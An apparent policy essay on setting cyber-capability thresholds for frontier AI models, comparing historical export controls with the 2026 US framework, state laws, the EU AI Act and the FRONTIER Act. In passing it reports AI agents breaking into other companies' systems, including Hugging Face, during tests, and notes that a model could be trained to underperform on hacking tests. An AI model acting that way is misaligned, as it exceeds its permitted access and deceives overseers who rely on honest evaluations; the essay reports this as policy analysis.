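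In 1997, BXA, the Commerce Department bureau that later became BIS, told Congress that it tried to find the lowest computer speed at which export controls could still work. It put that speed at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) in 1995 and 7,000 in 1997. It said it could not control slower machines because manufacturers in Taiwan, Korea and China were making thousands of them.

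Wide availability is a sound reason to drop a control that no longer works, but it does not show that the computers have become harmless. In 2001 the US nuclear weapons agency concluded that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help Chinese weapons designers. A year later the export limit was 190,000 MTOPS.

### Clusters, forecasts and missing records

Congress required the president to justify each increase by addressing what other countries could supply, every military use of the newly decontrolled computers, and the effect on national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), the congressional auditor now called the Government Accountability Office, repeatedly found these justifications inadequate.

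One problem was that the limit applied to single machines, and a buyer could link many slower computers into a cluster that worked as one. In May 1999 a Commerce advisory committee reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. In August 2000 the president set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because of clustering. A computer centre in India that Commerce had already listed as a weapons proliferation risk was advertising its own cluster design.

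Officials had chosen a limit of 28,000 MTOPS because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. Their report to Congress discussed only 22 of the 172 known military uses for computers up to the new limit, and did not assess how any of those uses would affect national security. GAO also complained in 2000 that neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", the terms officials had used to justify an earlier increase.

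The rise to 190,000 MTOPS rested on an incorrect forecast. The White House named ten companies that it expected to be selling 32-processor servers of about that speed by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server by May. Commerce had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had already made its case informally. The old limit also restricted little trade. In 2001 exporters applied for 16 licences for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and Commerce approved all but one.

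The State Department replied that these gaps did not matter much because clusters had already made the limit unenforceable. In response, GAO cited an October 2001 Defense Department analysis that found clusters less capable than purpose-built machines. This fits awkwardly with GAO's earlier use of clusters to show that the controls had failed. But a cluster could match a supercomputer's rated speed and still be less useful, because without a manufacturer's software its operators had to do much of the scheduling by hand. Two AI models with the same score on one test may also differ in how useful they are in practice.

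In 2006 officials replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS could overstate a computer's scientific power by up to a factor of two because it counted simple operations that cheap processors had become good at. The new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, counts only high-precision calculations, in trillions per second (teraflops). It multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, a specialised design valuable for military work, and by 0.3 for ordinary ones. The limit was 0.75, so a vector machine needed a licence above about 0.83 teraflops (0.75 ÷ 0.9) and an ordinary machine only above 2.5 (0.75 ÷ 0.3).

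This was a better fix than raising the old limit again, because it relaxed controls on computers that China could already assemble and kept them on computers that were harder to get. AI regulators will need to do something similar when a test becomes saturated.

The new number was still hard to defend. GAO's *President’s Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials had no record of why they chose 0.75 over the other levels they had considered. Since 2002, Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions, and 28 of them would no longer need a licence under the new threshold.

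### Encryption and hacking tools

The United States limited encryption exports by key length. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Each additional bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. From the end of 1996, companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that had cost less than $250,000.

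The fixed US limits on key length for exported encryption did more harm each year, because faster computers made the permitted products easier to break. Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling stronger ones. In January 2000 the US government dropped the limits for most commercial products, giving up most of its power to block sales. It kept restrictions on embargoed countries and some government customers, and it still required a technical review before export, which let it learn what companies were selling.

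The old limit was causing security problems as late as 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on weak "export-grade" keys because the software still supported them.

The controls on hacking tools had a different weakness, their definition. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls, agreed to control products for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", and the technology for developing it. They were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. In May 2015 BIS proposed a US rule that would have required a licence for exports to almost every destination.

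Security researchers objected that the proposal's wording also described their own work. A company might have needed a licence to send an exploit to its engineers in another country, or to explain a flaw to the foreign firm that had to fix it. BIS did not adopt the proposal. The United States renegotiated with the other Wassenaar members, who agreed in 2017 to exempt technical exchanges for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. BIS published a narrower rule in October 2021, with an exception for much ordinary security work.

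The researchers greatly improved the rule, but the American version came almost eight years after the international agreement. An AI threshold that took that long would be out of date before it took effect.

### The legal tools for revision

Section 4817, the 2018 provision that Lutnick cited in June, already requires officials to consider foreign progress when they identify an emerging technology to control. They must also consider how controls would affect American development and how well the controls would limit the technology's spread. But they only have to consider these factors, so they could impose a control even if they knew a foreign open-weight model was catching up, and the control would not automatically end when that model drew level.

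A foreign availability assessment is well suited to ending an export control. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to check whether buyers can get items of comparable quality from non-American sources, in large enough quantities to make a US control ineffective. In 2015, after such an assessment, BIS eased controls on a type of plasma etching equipment, which chipmakers use to cut circuits.

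Quantity would be easy to establish for an open-weight model, since anyone can copy the files. Quality would be disputed unless BIS had said beforehand which tests count. BIS would also need enough staff to run those tests. Senior Commerce officials told GAO in 2002 that the department lacked the resources for such assessments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could publish the tests in a temporary export category called 0Y521. Its *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) created the category for items, such as emerging technologies, that warrant control but don't yet have a category of their own. The Y stands for a letter indicating the type of item, so software goes under 0D521. The Defense and State departments must agree to each entry.

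An entry in the 0Y521 series of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the US government has proposed the control to the relevant international group (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021). When the entry expires, the item moves to a residual class that seldom needs a licence, unless BIS has assigned it to a permanent category. Software for analysing satellite and aerial images stayed in the series for the full three years from January 2020 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement*, 2022).

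The Department of Commerce's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which contains the list, allows officials to identify an item by model number or by a broader description that need not be specific to one company. An entry could therefore name Mythos 5 or cover any model that completes a stated cyber range in three of ten runs with its safeguards off and a fixed harness and token budget. The broader entry would give developers the published criterion that Mayer Brown suggested, but would not settle whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

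### Three designs for an AI threshold

Suppose a regulator had set a threshold in June 2026 at the level of Mythos 5 and required permission for the general release of any model above it. The regulator could have kept the level fixed, moved it with the frontier, or let the restriction expire once an open-weight model passed the same test. The table shows roughly what each design would have covered six months later.

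| Design | Still restricted in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Fixed level | Mythos 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro and all stronger models |
| Moves with the frontier | Only the strongest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Expires on an open-weight match | Nothing under a network intrusion test; Mythos 5 and stronger models under an exploit-writing test, unless an open-weight model has passed it |

A fixed threshold is predictable, and it continues to cover a capability that can still do damage after it has spread. But more models reach it every month. The US Bureau of Export Administration warned in 1997 that its limit of 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) might soon apply to video games. AI thresholds will become outdated faster, because the length of cyber task that the best models can handle has been doubling every few months, while processor power doubled every eighteen months. A fixed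 threshold therefore suits duties that developers can meet cheaply, such as testing and monitoring. If it were used for licensing, officials would soon be reviewing closed models no more dangerous than ones that criminals could download.

A threshold that moved with the frontier would let the regulator concentrate on a few models, but it might exempt the others too early. GPT-6 Astra later solved a cyber range that Mythos 5 could not. OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical in September, about two months before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A regulator that raised the threshold in response would have exempted Mythos 5 while nobody could yet download a comparable model. A stronger closed model does not show whether attackers can get the weaker one's capability elsewhere. A moving threshold makes more sense for deciding which models to test first.

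The expiring restriction deals directly with availability. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, contained a similar idea. It controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted those less powerful than the best open-weight model. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule, so this way of comparing models was never tested in practice.

In 2026, the choice of test would have affected how long the restriction on Mythos 5 lasted. If one completion of The Last Ones had been enough, Kimi K3's single success in the July tests by CAISI and AISI would have ended the restriction once Moonshot published the weights, roughly seven weeks after Anthropic released Mythos 5. If the test had used the three newer ranges, the restriction would have lasted until November, or until AISI reported its results in December, because AISI found a match only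 in Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the test had measured exploit writing, the restriction might still be in force, since Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models at that skill in July.

Testing with few runs could also produce strange results. If the pass mark were three successes in ten on the easier Doing Life range, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have passed the test for ending the restriction, but Mythos 5, with only two successes, would never have been restricted.

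For expiry to work, the regulator would have to name a test for each skill in advance and run it on the published weights. A developer's forecast that an open-weight rival is about to appear should not be enough to trigger expiry, given what happened with the 32-processor servers. The experience with clusters suggests that testers should also give cheap open-weight models many attempts in the best available harness, because attackers can combine tools in ways that a test of one model alone would miss.

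The regulator would also need a new, higher threshold ready before the old one expired. Otherwise, ending the restriction on Mythos 5 would also end it for GPT-6.2 Astra, even though no open-weight model had matched Astra. When the old threshold expired, the government could stop restricting access but still require a review before release, as with encryption.

The 0Y521 category would need some adjustment to work this way. An entry made in June 2026 would normally run until June 2027, about seven months after the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public. BIS would have to either write the expiry test into the entry or remove the entry early after a foreign availability assessment.

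### What five months gives defenders

Restricting Mythos 5 would not necessarily have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro. Unless Moonshot was training on Mythos 5's answers, it could have finished its own model on the same day with or without the restriction. The restriction mainly affects who can use the capability in the meantime. AISI describes this period as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

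Five months is a short time for this work. Researchers who report a flaw commonly give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before publishing the details. Users then have to install the fix. Verizon's 2024 Data Breach Investigations Report found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch's release to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using. If both steps took that long, a flaw found on the first day would still be open on half of the affected systems after 145 days, or almost five months. Many software makers work faster than the 90-day limit, but defenders would also find many of the flaws well after the first day.

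There is some evidence that defenders used the time they had in 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, maintainers had patched hardly any of the vulnerabilities the model had found, but by late September software makers were issuing patches at a record rate. Nobody has shown how much of the increase came from defenders' early access to restricted models. Defenders could also use GPT-5.5, which was on general sale for most of the period.

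A count of patches doesn't show whether anyone installed them. A published patch can even help attackers target systems that haven't installed it, as GLM 5.3's Firefox exploits showed. Better evidence would come from tracking a sample of the flaws that restricted models found and measuring how many systems were still vulnerable when an open-weight model could exploit those flaws. If hospitals and power companies were still exposed by then, a longer restriction on closed models would do little to protect them, and money might be better spent on helping them install updates.

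The benefit also depends on defenders having the model during the delay. Under the June controls, Anthropic's security partners went two weeks without Mythos 5, and foreign organisations waited longer than American ones, even though many run the same software.

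## Who is covered, who decides and what they can enforce

A threshold has no effect until a law or order gives someone the power to apply it. The United States has a voluntary federal scheme based on a secret test of hacking ability, and state laws with public criteria that do not measure hacking ability. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Secretary temporarily suspend a model. The European Union can evaluate models and fine the companies behind them.

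| Regime | Who is covered | Is the criterion public? | Who decides | What follows | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers who volunteer a closed model with strong cyber skills | No | Director of the NSA | Government access for up to 30 days | None under the order |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Large developers, by training compute and revenue | Yes | The developer, under its own framework; state officials enforce | Published frameworks, incident reports, fines; outside audits in Illinois | Courts |
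| EU AI Act | Developers anywhere that offer a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" in the EU | Yes | European Commission | Risk assessment, incident reports, fines, limits on sale | EU courts |
| FRONTIER Act (not yet law) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Yes | Licensed private verifiers; Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Reports, audits, fines, temporary bans | Hearing, then a federal court |

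### The voluntary scheme

Under the White House order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. If the model counts, the developer can help choose which trusted partners get it after a government review of up to 30 days.

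A rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Thirty days is enough to run an existing test, since testers can make many attempts at once, but not to build a harder one if the model passes easily. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review could be too short to identify risks and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

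The order does not authorise a mandatory licence, but it leaves agencies with their powers under other laws. Ten days after the order, Commerce used one of those powers against Anthropic. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but says it sets up a significant system for reviewing models. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That description would be accurate if officials punished developers who declined to take part, and the events of June gave developers some reason to expect punishment.

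The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that thought the NSA had wrongly designated its model could not appeal under the order, and neither could a bank left off the list of trusted partners.

### A framework that companies have to remember

The White House classified the test and the thresholds. It finished the framework in August and left it unclassified but did not publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 August officials presented the framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies at the meeting agreed to it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The companies could not scan or photograph the document, and in September *Scoop* (Axios, 2026) reported that they were essentially relying on memory.

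A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, according to people briefed on the August meetings (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. A source told Axios in September that the government was basically assuming industry knew what it meant.

The phrase "state-of-the-art" could greatly affect which models the framework covers. Suppose another American company finishes a closed model in December 2026 that is as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Commerce put export controls on a model at that level in June, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since moved well ahead. The developer could reasonably conclude that its model is not state of the art and that the framework does not apply.

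Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to release. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs and limited employee access. Nolan thinks the access limits may apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would address a risk that many earlier proposals missed, since a company can use a dangerous model internally before selling it.

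It is hard to tell who has taken part. Later in August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said, "We want access to all the models." He named no companies and did not disclose whether any had handed over an unreleased model, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The framework was still unpublished when Conner wrote in mid-October, so outsiders could not check whether the NSA had designated even GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself rated Critical.

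Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out before the meeting that those that officials did not brief also have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing the terms. Nolan reports that critics with different politics dislike the secrecy. ARI, which wants stronger rules, said on X that a rulebook known only to technology companies doesn't work. Adam Thierer of R Street, who usually wants fewer rules, complained of a licensing regime behind closed doors.

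### Secret tasks and a secret pass mark

The government has a good reason to classify part of the test. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model on them, perhaps by accident, and the score would then be a poor measure of the model's capability.

But the pass mark can be public even if the tasks are secret. The NSA could publish the skill it tests, the tools and token budget it allows, and the success rate that counts as a pass, while keeping the simulated networks and their flaws classified. A developer could then build a practice range and estimate months ahead whether its model would qualify.

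Publishing the threshold score might tempt developers to keep their models just below it. That is a good outcome if the models really lack the skill. But keeping the threshold secret would do little to stop a developer from faking a low score, because the developer can train its model to do badly at anything that looks like a hacking test.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as assessors. These centres have secure facilities and suitable staff, and they do not depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies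 would still make the final decision. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners.

This would be an improvement, and the government would not have to reveal any tasks. However, the centres already work under Defense Department contracts, and the NSA, whose test they would be checking, is part of that department, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

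The NSA is also a customer and has been using versions of Mythos experimentally to evaluate weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. An agency that wants early access to strong models has an interest in designating many of them. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to put a civilian agency in charge whose decisions others can see and question.

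### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue figure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and could be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in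 2028.

None of these laws sets a test for hacking ability. They address a model's cyber skills mainly through the framework its developer writes. The incident rules also have gaps. Axios reports that the state laws do not cover incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A law that makes a company follow its own framework depends on what the framework says. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cybersecurity. Fortune reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which is a law of this kind. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against the model misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant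 to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

ARI takes the case as a warning that an ambiguous framework can let a company put release ahead of its own safety process. OpenAI may have been sincere about what it meant, but it wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation. Even if California proved a violation, OpenAI could reword the rule before its next release.

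This kind of law can also discourage clear promises, because prosecutors can check a commitment to a specific safeguard at a specific test score but not a promise of "appropriate measures". Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold for the company to violate. A legislature could reduce the problem by telling courts to read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, as they often do with insurance policies. It would still need to set a minimum standard for companies that promise very little.

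### What compute and revenue miss

Legislators use compute and revenue thresholds because people would probably disagree about what "dangerous" covers in a statute. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* discusses the resulting mismatch between a rule's purpose and what its wording covers as misspecification.

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters in use multiplied by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. An invented model with 50 billion active parameters and 40 trillion tokens would need about

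6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The EU presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, so its rules would cover this model. California and the FRONTIER Act set the threshold at 10^26, about eight times what the model's training used. Even if the model were excellent at writing exploits, neither American text would impose extra duties on its developer.

Distillation widens the gap. Suppose one company trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and another uses that model's answers to train a small model with 2 × 10^24. The FRONTIER Act counts a model's original training run and later modifications, but its definition does not mention the compute behind another company's answers. The small model would therefore be at one-fiftieth of the threshold, however good it had become at hacking. Training compute also excludes the compute attackers use to run a model,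 although a small model with a good harness and many attempts can do much more than its size suggests.

Revenue can be just as misleading, because a company that gives its best model away may earn very little from it. The FRONTIER Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a start-up that had spent $20 billion in three years but earned only $40 million would be in the lowest tier. Compute is also hard to check for foreign models, because an American official would have to estimate the figure for a Chinese open-weight model or trust its developer.

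The advantages of proxies are that a regulator can apply them before training is finished and that they spare small companies the cost of proving their models harmless. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI laws should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. This makes sense for duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting weights and controlling internal use. ARI objects that dangerous capabilities also spread through published research, open weights and distillation, which no single developer controls. That objection is hard to answer for hacking, because those are the main ways the capability leaves the large companies.

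### The Commission's powers

The EU AI Act can cover a small model with exceptional cyber skills, because the European Commission can designate models for their capabilities as well as their compute. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* contrasts the EU's public criteria with the classified American benchmark. However, the code of practice lets developers decide how much risk to accept, so the EU also lacks a common standard for acceptable hacking risk.

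Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to regulators. The United States has no equivalent federal requirement.

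The Commission's first major cases may concern hacking by the models themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the two developers how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

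The companies may have a defence, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, as The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale but would have much less power over a dangerous experiment before release. A cyber regulator needs authority over both, because a model that breaks into a company during a test can do as much damage as one that a criminal pays to use.

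### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with the introduced version as its latest text.

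The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months, and each tier adds to the duties of the tier above it in the table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
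| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Have a licensed verifier judge, at least every six months, whether the framework is adequate |

The bill uses licensed verifiers to address the weakness that GPT-5.3-Codex exposed. An ordinary auditor checks whether a company followed its framework, while a licensed verifier also checks whether the framework is good enough. King praises this approach in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* because it doesn't write detailed technical standards into law, where they would soon be out of date.

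This flexibility means two developers could face different cyber tests, because each verifier proposes its own benchmarks when it applies for a licence. The verifier then has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with alarming hacking skills could therefore pass if the verifier expected it to bring large medical benefits. The Commerce Department could impose a common cyber test through its power to set minimum requirements for assessments, but the bill does not oblige it to.

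Under the bill, officials could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. They would have to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Yet such advances let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold.

The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves partly open whether a developer can defend its model by pointing to what rival models do. The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not excuse its model's answers by showing that a rival's model gives the same ones. But for help with a cyber weapon, it counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", and a developer might argue that anything a downloadable model can do is publicly available. Congress should clarify whether that is so before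 a court has to decide.

### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a named model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and could do so without warning if the danger left no time to give one. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts.

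This would give developers much better protection than the June export letters did. The order would have to describe the danger, state the criteria for lifting it and set out any repair that would remove the risk. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days and get a decision within 30. At the hearing, the developer would see the information the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary would have to prove the case. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days.

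A court could not normally review the order until it became final. The June controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before any judge reviewed it, unless Anthropic had brought a constitutional claim. The Secretary would not have to say whether rival models presented the same danger. The emergency power is therefore still a model-specific trigger, although it requires reasons and has a time limit.

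To stop officials from avoiding these rules, the bill makes emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But Lutnick's June letter cited possible diversion to foreign military-intelligence users, and Commerce could argue that this is a different ground and use export law again.

### Other proposals

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording, which it called "not precise enough".

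Requiring the government to get a court's approval first would have protected Anthropic from a letter like the one it got in June. Judges can act within a day in an emergency, so the requirement would cause less delay than it might seem. It would be harder to meet if the government's evidence were secret or incomplete, which is when officials most want to act quickly. The FRONTIER Act's short provisional order handles that situation better, though some early review by a judge would make it fairer.

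OpenAI's policy blueprint would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". The plan would also strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models and fund defences in cybersecurity and other areas. Copying the state laws would also copy their compute and revenue criteria. The central evaluator would be more useful for cyber, because it could give every developer the same test if Congress told it to.

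The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing new duties on developers in frontier risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that similar language in the larger draft the bill came from could displace existing state frontier laws. Giving up state regulation in these areas would be worthwhile only if the federal regime worked and officials enforced it.

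An older proposal comes closer to compulsory common testing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to test every model above a compute threshold before it goes on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could give all these models the same cyber test, but models below the threshold would go untested even if they had strong cyber skills.

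None of these plans would apply one cyber test to every developer. The executive order sets a single benchmark but covers only developers of closed models who volunteer. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal would improve the checking but keep participation voluntary. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make participation compulsory but select developers by compute. Congress could combine these approaches most simply by requiring a common federal test and letting officials call in any model, whatever its size, that early results suggest is dangerous.

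### A model published abroad

Even that combination would not give officials control over a model that a foreign company has already published. The White House framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials told industry in August they were considering extending it to open-weight models. But because the framework is voluntary, an extension would mostly affect American developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer says the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

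As written, the FRONTIER Act and the EU AI Act could cover a foreign developer. The FRONTIER bill applies to developers in "interstate or foreign commerce" and counts letting others copy a model as deploying it. An emergency order under the bill would also cover later models trained largely on the named model's outputs, which addresses distillation more directly than the compute threshold does. However, the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them, so it probably wouldn't bind a Chinese company that had distilled the model on its own.

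A regulator's power over a foreign developer depends on what the developer could lose. If a company wants European customers, the Commission can threaten to fine it or exclude it from the market. A company with no revenue or staff in Europe can ignore that threat. In either case, people who have already downloaded a model's weights keep their copies.

Governments have more power over the businesses that make foreign models easy to use. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered an order in 2025 that would have required American companies hosting Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, and other officials considered an advisory against using their models. These measures could keep a risky model out of American hospitals and banks,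 but they would do little to stop a criminal from running it on his own computer. They could also deprive defenders of a cheap tool.

Once a foreign model's weights are public, a government can still test it without the developer's permission, as CAISI has done with several Chinese models. If the model passes the common cyber test, officials can warn defenders and decide which repairs are most urgent. The June order created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate searches for vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whichever country the model comes from.
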